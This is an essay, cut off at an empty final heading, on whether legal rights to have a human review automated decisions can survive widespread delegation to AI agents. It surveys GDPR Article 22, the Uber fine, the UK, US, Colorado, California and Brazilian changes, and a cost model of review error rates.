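# Whether human-review rights can survive pervasive delegation to capable AI agents

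## What human-review rights promise, and what AI agents change

A human-review right entitles someone, by law or by a published promise, to have a person decide a matter, review it, or take over from an automated system. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the idea as an emerging legal response to a shift of power from human to machine decision makers in fields including welfare, employment, and bail. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper on protecting Americans from harmful automation, includes a case that illustrates the problem. A hospital's software mixed up a patient's medication history with her dog's, and the hospital wrongly denied her pain medication. Even after she tracked down the explanation herself, her doctors were afraid to override the system, so she went without pain relief.

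The patient had doctors and the correct explanation, but no doctor who was willing to act on it. Her case is slightly awkward for anyone who thinks the remedy is simply to put a human in charge.

Her hospital's software was presumably not very advanced. It is harder to say whether a promise of human review stays workable once AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) make most decisions, make them well, and cost far less than the people who would check them.

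### The Blueprint's fifth principle

The Blueprint came out in October 2022, after a year of public consultation. Its five principles apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The definition of an automated system includes software that only helps an official decide, as well as software that decides alone.

In the fifth principle, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", the White House held that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative, "where appropriate", without disadvantage. They should also have timely access to a person who can consider and remedy the problem if the system fails, produces an error, or reaches a result they want to contest. In sensitive domains such as criminal justice, employment, education and health, a person should consider the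 matter before any high-risk decision, for example a prison sentence or a course of medical care.

Opting out is available only "where appropriate", which depends on "reasonable expectations in a given context", with attention to accessibility and especially harmful impacts. But people's expectations follow practice. Someone who has dealt only with software since the age of eighteen may not reasonably expect a human caseworker, even though someone who has always dealt with one would. If institutions hand most of their work to machines, the expectation that supports the opt-out could weaken even if its wording stays the same.

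The White House was much more exact about what makes review effective. When a reviewer overrules a decision, the institution should enter the new decision in every component of the system, undo the consequences of the old one, and guard against repeating the error. Staffing should rise with the stakes. A person should be available immediately where time is critical, as with voting, building access, health care or the withholding of wages. Staff should have regular training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Institutions should also publish how many people ask for a human, what kinds of request they make, and the average and longest waits. The White House conceded that a human fallback will sometimes be wrong too, but valued it as a check on the system's power.

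The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated in a disclaimer that the Blueprint is non-binding, is not US government policy, and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. It also acknowledged that some principles might not suit law enforcement or national security. The document is now kept on an archived government website as historical material. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, is binding law. Its Article 22, reproduced in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing".

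### Five forms of the right

The phrase "the right to a human decision" covers at least five arrangements, which differ in when a person becomes involved and what triggers that involvement. Huq observed in 2020 that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely.

| Form | When a person comes in | What brings the person in |
|---|---|---|
| Review on request | After the automated decision | A challenge from the affected individual |
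| Opt-out | Before the system decides or serves | A choice by the affected individual |
| Human fallback | When the system fails, errs or meets a challenge | A breakdown or a complaint |
| Required human involvement | Before the decision takes effect | A rule that binds the institution |
| Exclusion of machines | From start to finish | A rule that reserves the whole decision for people |

Other writers use broader categories. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the subject, distinguishes three main forms of the right: contesting an AI decision before a human reviewer, opting out, and excluding machines from particular kinds of decision. The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human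 Interaction* makes much the same distinctions. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, also includes a right to choose contact with a human being rather than a robot, unless competing legitimate grounds override it. This right concerns service more than decisions. For example, a bank customer may want to talk to someone without disputing anything.

Fallback belongs in its own row because it does not require a disputed decision either. In the Blueprint's example, a building manager opens the door when the card reader fails, even though nobody has appealed a decision.

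The more important difference for what follows is who carries the burden. Review on request and opt-out require the affected individual to act first. That person has to know that an automated system was involved, know that a human alternative exists, and have the energy to pursue it. The institution's costs rise with the number of people who do. Required human involvement protects people who never complain, but the institution has to pay for a person's attention on every decision the rule covers, so its costs rise with the number of decisions even if nobody objects.

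Human involvement can also be required yet have little effect on a decision. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes another patient, Elizabeth Amirault, who went to a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in August 2022 in severe pain. She recalled a nurse practitioner telling her that her Narx Score was so high that he could not give her any narcotics. The company Bamboo Health computes Narx Scores from patients' histories of controlled-substance prescriptions. It says its tools should never replace physicians' decisions, and a clinician did formally make this one. By Amirault's account, though, he spoke as if the score had settled it. Her recollection is the only evidence of the exchange, and he may have had other reasons. The case still shows how hard it can be for an outsider to tell whether a person made a decision or merely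 passed on a result.

### What changes when institutions delegate to agents

A conventional scoring system takes in a file and returns a number, and a clerk carries out the remaining steps. An agent is given a goal, such as clearing a week's insurance claims, and works out the steps itself. It looks up records, operates other software, acts on what it finds and goes on to the next claim. The consultancy EY lists the typical features of agents as acting autonomously, understanding context, making decisions and acting on them, pursuing complex goals step by step, and needing limited or no supervision. Delegation means that an institution or individual hands a task or decision to such a system.

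Agents are improving quickly, and large organisations have begun to give them real authority. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found fast gains that are getting harder to measure. In a December survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026).

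Delegation lowers the cost of each decision, so agencies make more of them. An agency that could afford to check each recipient's eligibility once a year can now check every week. Suppose an agency used to make 10,000 decisions a year and one in fifty was challenged, which meant 200 reviews. If AI agents make a million decisions and people challenge the same share, the agency must conduct 20,000 reviews. It used to draw its reviewers from the caseworkers who made the decisions, but it has automated those jobs and must now employ people solely to review.

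Volume puts even more pressure on human approval before the fact. EconoTimes reports that in the EY survey, 54% of respondents whose organisations could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. This is an association in self-reported data, but it fits a plausible pattern in which organisations that trust their ability to catch mistakes afterwards see less reason to have a person approve each step beforehand.

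AI agents also make it harder to identify what needs review. In a claim for housing support, one agent might read the documents, another match the claimant's name to a payroll record, another calculate income, and another draft the refusal and stop the payment. If the name match was wrong, a reviewer who rechecks the calculation will still find it correct. The patient with the dog's prescriptions was already in a similar position, since the error lay in her record and the refusal came later. Most review rights assume an identifiable decision, but a chain of agents may produce an outcome through a dozen small steps that nobody would have called decisions. The outcome is also harder to undo, because other agents may have acted on it before the reviewer opened the file. The paper on the right to human decision adds that the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is not always clear, and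 that hybrid deciders will blur it further.

The person on the other side may have an agent as well. In EY's (2026) survey of more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets, 16% of consumers had used AI that acts for them without human involvement in the previous six months (CXM, *Consumers Are Already Letting AI Make Decisions for Them, EY Finds*). An agent that can fill in a form can presumably also write an appeal. That would help people who now give up because the process is tiring or confusing, but it would also send far more cases to the same reviewers. Agents could also reduce the number of appeals, because one told to get a refund quickly might accept the automated route without its user ever learning that human review was available. In EY's December survey, 19% of organisations let agents sign and execute contracts. If a customer's agent deals with a company's agent, the first human to look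 at the agreement may be the one who reviews the complaint.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Whether human-review rights can survive depends on whether institutions can afford enough competent people to honour them at the volume agents produce, and whether outcomes improve when those people step in. People who doubt that human review will last tend to argue both points at once, but the two questions need separate answers because a right could fail on either one alone. A large budget can pay for more reviewers without making them better than the system they check, and even excellent reviewers are of little use to the public if the institution can afford only a handful.

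AI agents are not always cheap to run. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) judged that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on the market. About 20% of respondents to the survey in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) said operating costs had constrained their use of AI. The cost difference between an agent and its human checker will therefore vary considerably from task to task. Oversight also takes time. In an IBM and Oxford Economics survey of 1,667 executives, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026).

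Late-2026 evidence on the capability of AI agents is uneven. METR usually measures capability by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours. Time horizons have grown exponentially, doubling about every four months in the original plot. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for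 an employee.

These were research tasks, not benefit claims, but the split between checkable work and judgment probably matters for review rights too. A human reviewer may soon have little to add on checkable questions, such as whether a claimant's income exceeds a threshold, but may keep an advantage for longer on matters of judgment, such as whether she had a good excuse for missing a deadline. Agents also still make mistakes often enough that someone needs to be available to step in. In EY's December survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous year that required intervention or remediation, though EY did not ask how serious the problems were.

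### Four tests of survival

Whether a human-review right has survived depends on what counts as survival. A strict but fair standard has four parts, and a right must meet all of them.

A human-review right must remain in law, granted by a binding rule that someone can enforce. It must be usable in practice, so that people can find the route to human review, take it without unreasonable effort, and get an answer while the answer still matters. It must be able to correct wrong outcomes, which requires a reviewer with the authority, competence, information and time to change the result, and an institution that carries out the change. It must also remain affordable to provide, year after year, at the volume of decisions the institution makes.

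Some of these are often present without the others. Many companies with automated call centres let callers dial zero to reach an operator. That option is usable, but where no law requires it, a company can drop it at any time. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, and no human alternative was readily available. A right of appeal that began after the application would have done little for an applicant without a phone. The hospital patient reached her doctors but could not get the error corrected. Ballot curing does better, because at least 24 US states have laws that let voters fix a ballot that a signature-matching system has wrongly flagged. Election officials contact these voters by phone, email or post, and the vote counts if the correction succeeds.

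Success on one test can also cause failure on another. An agency that makes appeals easy will get more of them, and if it holds its budget steady by giving reviewers only a few minutes per file, their decisions will be less accurate. It could protect accuracy by letting the queue grow, but then decisions would come too late to be useful. More funding avoids this choice while it lasts. The Blueprint's example of human help with an online system is the health-care navigators who guide people through insurance sign-up forms, and the plan to train and certify more than 1,500 of them for the 2022 plan year depended on an increase in federal funding.

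## The legal record: what has been enacted, weakened and enforced

If cheap automation were eroding human-review rights, some of the damage should show in legislation. So far legislators have mostly kept these rights, and some have added new ones. But several have moved human involvement from before the decision to after it, or excused institutions when review costs too much. In Brazil, a president removed the requirement that a human conduct the review.

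### Article 22, clause by clause

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and many later laws on automated decisions either copy its Article 22 or react against it. Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A mortgage refusal would normally qualify, but a film recommendation would not. European data protection authorities read the paragraph as a prohibition, so an institution has to involve a person from the start, even if nobody objects.

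Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three situations: when the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. Under paragraph 3, an institution relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards, though Article 22 does not expressly require human intervention to be one of them. Paragraph 4 bars these decisions from using sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the institution must also have suitable safeguards in place.

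An institution that qualifies for the contract or consent exception no longer has to involve a human in the decision itself. It only has to offer human review on request, which is usually much cheaper. How well Article 22 works in practice therefore depends heavily on how broadly regulators and courts read those exceptions.

The GDPR contains no general exemption for expense, so a bank cannot refuse a customer's request for human intervention merely because reviewers are expensive. Article 12 normally requires institutions to handle these requests free of charge. They can charge a fee or refuse only if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because the same person keeps repeating it.

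### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the prohibition no longer applies once a person takes a real part in the decision. The easiest way to escape it would be to have an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends, or to buy the recommendation from another company and claim that neither party automated the decision.

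The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed recommendations bought from another company in a December 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a score and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could hardly have explained the score either, because it had not calculated it.

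The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan almost every time. If the law had covered only the lender's final step, nobody would have had to explain the scoring to the applicant.

This reasoning could be useful against chains of AI agents. In the housing-support example, a court that followed SCHUFA could treat the mistaken name match as the decision, because every later step relied on it. But the court in SCHUFA set no threshold for "drawing strongly" on a score. A loan officer who follows the score 99 times in 100 is presumably drawing strongly on it, but the case of one who follows it 70 times in 100 is much less clear.

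Loan officers have better reason to follow an accurate score than a poor one. If they do follow it more often, the accurate score is more likely to count as the decision, and Article 22 may cover more cases as systems improve. A legislator who thinks that good systems need less human review would want the opposite.

The same court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. Such an account matters for review on request because it is difficult to contest a decision without knowing what produced it.

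### What counts as meaningful involvement

In SCHUFA, a lender deferred to a credit score that another company had calculated. More often, an employee signs off on the output of the institution's own system, and the dispute is over whether the employee was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, stated in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that an institution cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to oversee it and should consider all the relevant data.

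The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in a civil case drivers brought against Uber over deactivated accounts. Uber argued that its staff reviewed suspected fraud before deactivating anyone. The court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had or how they could influence the result.

In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers the reviewer, the design of the software, the work process and how the organisation allocates responsibility. Even a senior employee may be unable to intervene properly when working under time pressure or with a confusing screen.

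Regulators usually ask that reviewers have authority, competence and information, but none of the standards described here sets a minimum time per file. A caseworker who has full authority and a training certificate but must review forty files an hour might satisfy most of the wording. Reviewers' time is also what makes review expensive, so an institution under financial pressure will probably cut it before anything a regulator can check from a job description.

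### The Uber fine

The largest test of Article 22 so far began when 171 French Uber drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which submitted them to the French regulator. Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch regulator, the AP, handled the case under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" procedure, which gives one national authority the lead in a cross-border matter.

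The AP's findings concern events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or customer reviews that were too low. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The AP concluded that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about how it made those decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

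On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." She did not dispute that a company may rate its drivers or dismiss them for fraud. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the case was entirely about the absence of a person when the driver lost his income. Rijo also notes that the GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber, so the AP imposed roughly 46% of the maximum.

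Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The appeal could reduce the fine or overturn it.

Even so, a company that expected a fine this large would have had a strong financial reason to hire human reviewers. If a full-time reviewer costs €50,000 a year, the fine would pay for about 16,500 years of work, or 3,300 reviewers throughout the five calendar years from 2018 to 2022. The comparison is rough because the fine covers the failure to inform drivers as well as the lack of human review.

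Companies may not expect it, however. A driver whom Uber deactivated in 2018 waited eight years for the decision, and he would have to claim compensation separately because the fine does not go to him. The AP could act because the software had left a clear record of cases in which no person was involved. A company that pays someone to glance at each deactivation would be much harder to prosecute, even if the drivers were no better off.

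The EDPB plans a coordinated enforcement action for 2027 in which several national authorities will examine recruitment in parallel. Recruitment is a sensible choice because rejected applicants seldom learn who or what rejected them.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While the AP was finishing its case, the EU was already discussing whether to change the rule it was based on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. It would reword Article 22 as a permission, allowing a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing if one of the three existing exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this abandons the current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

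Lawyers can argue about how much the order of the words matters, since the exceptions are formally the same three. The change to the contract exception is more consequential. The Commission wanted it to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a company whose employees could assess an application has some difficulty arguing that automation is necessary. This limits the exception, since an insurer, for example, can nearly always find a person to assess a claim. Under the Commission's wording, the availability of employees would no longer count against the company.

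Member states were reluctant. The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the change to Article 22 completely, as EDRi noted with approval in *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presidency note of 17 April, describes a later text that restored part of the change. That text kept the prohibition and the rights-based wording but moved the Commission's idea to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the articles. Under the recital, an institution assessing whether an automated decision is necessary for a contract would not have to show that only a machine could make it.

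This is less of a compromise than it appears. It would keep the prohibition in the text but widen the most commercially useful exception. People subject to contract decisions would still have the right to human intervention afterwards, but they would have to ask for it.

Another change in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, would let an institution charge for a request, or refuse it, if it can demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. One example is sending large numbers of nearly identical requests only to cause harm. Under the draft, repeated requests are not automatically excessive. The change could matter once people use agents to write their appeals, because an agent that helps thousands of honest claimants would presumably produce nearly identical letters too, and institutions with long queues may be tempted to see them as abusive.

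The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament should settle its own position in February (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees, published in June, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and negotiations with the Council can start only after Parliament has voted. The original Article 22 remains in force until the two sides agree on a text.

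### Oversight duties in the AI Act, and a stronger right for platform workers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the organisations that develop and use AI systems. For "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, Article 14 requires developers to make human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

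Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an affected person may ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision, but she cannot demand a fresh decision from a human. For that, she would still need the GDPR or another law. The Act contributes to human-review rights mainly by requiring institutions to have somebody competent available.

They now have longer to find that person. An amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI embedded in products to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The deal that negotiators reached in May also set a new date for the duty to inform people under Article 26(11), according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology legislation. A sixteen-month delay is long for AI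 agents, though short for European legislation, and institutions will have built many of their systems before the oversight duties apply.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 strengthens human-review rights for people who find work through apps such as Uber. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Workers can ask for a review of certain decisions and must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and may not punish them for overriding a decision.

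That last protection addresses the kind of fear that stopped the hospital patient's doctors from overriding the software. Few laws protect reviewers, although a reviewer who fears for her job has no real authority. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how platforms will respond.

### The United Kingdom: from prohibition to permission

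The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new provisions came into force in February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means alone on almost any lawful ground in data protection law, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Restrictions like those in Article 22 survive mainly for sensitive data.

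Under the old rule, an employer that wanted software to reject job applicants had to show that automated rejection was necessary for a contract, find a statute that allowed it, or obtain explicit consent, which applicants can hardly give freely. Now the employer may be able to rely on its own legitimate interest in handling applications efficiently. A person would then review a rejection only if the applicant asked.

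The Act did strengthen the definition of a solely automated decision, which is now one with no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result. A token signature should therefore no longer take a decision outside the rules. Ministers can make regulations about which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so they could tighten or weaken the definition. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, addressed the new provisions in guidance in 2026. In its older guidance on AI, it already expected reviewers to weigh a recommendation actively and to have the authority to go against it.

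Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights doubts that the present law is adequate. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its report, found that people often do not know that AI is affecting them and that the legal landscape is "patchy and confused". Its examples included systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also objected that AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their products, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. It asked the government for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

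Low awareness is an especially serious problem for the UK's approach because Parliament has just made people more dependent on requesting review, and its committee reports that many will not know there is anything to request. The duty to inform people should help if organisations comply and people read the notices, but neither is safe to assume.

### The United States: a federal promise loses its opt-out

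The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. A lender must give reasons for refusing credit, and consumers can make a credit bureau reinvestigate an error in their file, but neither rule guarantees that a human will reconsider the decision.

For a while, the federal government tried to turn the Blueprint's non-binding fifth principle into an instruction to federal agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10. For AI that affected people's rights, it required agencies to provide timely human consideration and a possible remedy through a fallback and escalation system, and to offer a convenient opt-out in favour of a human alternative. Both duties applied only "where practicable".

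The opt-out had further limits. Agencies did not have to offer one for systems used solely to detect fraud, which are often the systems that stop people's benefits. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. These exceptions existed even when federal enthusiasm for human alternatives was at its height. Capable, cheap AI agents would make it easier to argue that the human alternative is less fair or too expensive.

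President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April. Under M-25-21, agencies must still provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI and, where appropriate, give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. The new memorandum dropped the general right to opt out. Agencies had a year to adopt the remaining practices.

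This is a smaller retreat than one might have expected from an administration eager to remove obstacles to AI. It kept review after the fact but dropped the choice to opt out of AI beforehand. But both memoranda are instructions from one part of the executive to another, so a new budget director can replace them without a vote in Congress. On the first of the four tests, the right has survived as an administrative practice, but not as binding law that an individual could enforce.

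### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must tell people before it uses automated technology for these decisions, and must generally let them opt out.

The rules define human involvement in unusually concrete terms. Someone must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If a person does all of this, the technology falls outside the rules, and the business avoids both the notice and the opt-out. Earlier drafts also covered systems that substantially helped a human decide, but the agency dropped that language in 2025 after businesses complained about the scope and the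 cost.

A business can also refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably choose this option because it requires less human work. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people apply for a loan and 5% would choose a human assessment if they could. If the lender offers the opt-out, it needs people for 5,000 full assessments. If it offers appeals instead, it might refuse 20,000 applicants. If 2% of them appeal, it needs people for only 400 reviews.

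In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad. McNerney pursued the same aim in 2026 with SB 947.

Colorado has changed its position more often than any other state. Its 2024 AI Act gave people the right to appeal adverse decisions by high-risk systems in areas such as employment, housing and insurance, with human review "if technically feasible". That qualification is weak, because having a person read a file is almost always technically feasible. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to June.

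In May 2026, Colorado replaced its original act, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. People who receive an adverse outcome can still request meaningful human review and reconsideration, but businesses must provide them only to the extent commercially reasonable. The attorney general could clarify what "commercially reasonable" requires in the 2026 rulemaking.

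A right to human review that applies only when review is commercially reasonable can shrink without any further action by the legislature. Suppose a company that screens tenants spends $10 on each automated check and $40 on a human review. Reviewing a few disputed cases looks like an ordinary cost of business. If agents cut the cost of a check to five cents and the company lowers its fees accordingly, a review costs 800 times as much as the original decision. The company could then argue that review is no longer commercially reasonable, even though it still costs $40 and the tenant needs a home just as much. The attorney general could prevent this by weighing the cost of review against the harm to the tenant.

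### Brazil removes the human

Brazil is the clearest case of a legislature granting human review and a government taking it away because of the expense. Article 20 of its 2018 general data protection law originally let people request that a natural person review decisions made solely by automated means. A provisional measure at the end of that year deleted the reference to a natural person. Congress restored a version of the requirement in 2019 and left the data protection authority to set the details according to each organisation's size and data volume.

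President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the restored paragraph in July 2019, largely on economic grounds. He argued that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit-risk analysis. This, he said, could reduce the supply of credit, raise its price, and affect inflation and monetary policy.

Brazil's Congress did not overturn the veto, so Brazilians kept a right to review but not to a human reviewer. As Article 20 is worded, a company can answer a complaint about one algorithm by running another. That might be a decent remedy if the second system is independent and has better information, but if it shares the first system's data and assumptions, it will repeat the mistake.

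Brazil's president vetoed the human-review requirement based on a forecast of its costs, before the law had taken effect and years before capable AI agents existed. Nobody had measured how many people would ask for review, and Congress had already offered a way to lighten the burden for small companies. The episode shows that a government may abandon human review because it fears the expense, before institutions have tried to pay for it. The decision may not be permanent, since in December 2024 the Senate approved an AI bill that included human review for high-risk systems.

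### Extended, narrowed and delayed

Several of these changes belong under more than one heading. The UK strengthened the definition of human involvement in the same Act that removed most of the prohibition. Colorado's new law creates a right that residents have never been able to use, but it is weaker than the one they were promised. Lawmakers have mostly narrowed required human involvement and opt-outs. Review on request has survived much better, although Brazil no longer requires a human to do it and Colorado requires it only to the extent commercially reasonable.

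| Direction | Change | Effect on the human's role |
|---|---|---|
| Extended | SCHUFA ruling, 2023 | A score can count as the decision if others draw strongly on it |
| Extended | EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide on suspensions and terminations |
| Extended | UK Act, definition of human involvement | Token involvement no longer avoids the safeguards |
| Extended | California privacy rules, from 2027 | People gain an opt-out or an appeal to a human |
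| Narrowed | UK Act, general restriction | Most decisions need a human only on request |
| Narrowed | US federal memorandum, 2025 | The opt-out disappears, and review and appeal remain |
| Narrowed | Colorado's replacement law, 2026 | Review depends on commercial reasonableness |
| Narrowed | Brazilian veto, 2019 | Review no longer requires a person |
| Narrowing under negotiation | EU proposal on Article 22 | More contract decisions could proceed without a person |
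| Delayed | EU AI Act | Oversight duties move to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Delayed | Colorado | The start moves from February 2026 to January 2027 |

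## What human review costs when AI decisions are cheap and mostly right

Brazil's veto and Colorado's test of commercial reasonableness both depend on what human review costs, so they are hard to judge without some arithmetic. The model below is deliberately small, and all its numbers are illustrative.

### Ten thousand appeals

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 appeals against refusals issued by an AI system, and each review costs $30 in staff time, for a total of $300,000. If 3,000 of the refusals were wrong and reviewers correct 80% of them, 2,400 people get what the agency owed them, at $125 per correction. If reviewers also wrongly reverse 5% of the 7,000 correct refusals, they add 350 errors, which still leaves the agency with 2,050 fewer errors than before.

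Now suppose the AI system is much better and only 300 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong. The reviewers are as good as before and cost the same, but they correct only 240 errors, at $1,250 each. They also wrongly reverse 485 of the 9,700 sound refusals. Reviewing the appeals now adds about twice as many errors as it removes.

The break-even point is easy to derive. Let p be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, s the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and f the share of right decisions that they wrongly reverse. The average appeal removes ps errors and adds (1 − p)f, so review reduces errors only if ps > (1 − p)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

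p > f/(s + f)

With s at 80% and f at 5%, the threshold is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. The formula does not include the price of a review, so below 5.9% even free reviews would do more harm than good if all errors counted equally. Reducing wrongful reversals also matters more than catching more wrong refusals. Halving wrongful reversals would lower the threshold to 3%, whereas catching every wrong refusal would lower it only to 4.8%.

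*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) derives a special case of this condition, in which the reviewer is equally accurate whether the system is right or wrong. Review then helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the cases under review. The paper tests this with simulated reviewers and software that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The break-even reviewer accuracy, according to the formula, was 93.05%. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Only experiments can establish how accurate real reviewers are.

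Few people would weigh all errors equally, though, because wrongly denying food stamps can leave a family hungry, while wrongly granting them costs the agency a modest sum. If a wrongful denial is w times as bad as a wrongful grant, review reduces total harm when wps > (1 − p)f. At p = 3%, w has to exceed 0.0485/0.024, or about 2. Anyone who thinks a wrongful denial is three times as bad should therefore favor keeping the reviewers, even though they create more errors than they fix.

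This still leaves out the $30 cost of the reviewer's time. If a wrongful grant costs the agency $1,000, wrongful reversals cost an average of $48.50 per appeal, and the reviewer's time brings the total to $78.50. Review is then worth its cost only if a wrongful denial does at least about $3,270 of harm, so w must be at least about 3.3. Losing a month's rent could easily do that much harm, but a wrongly refused $40 refund would not.

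### How the bill grows

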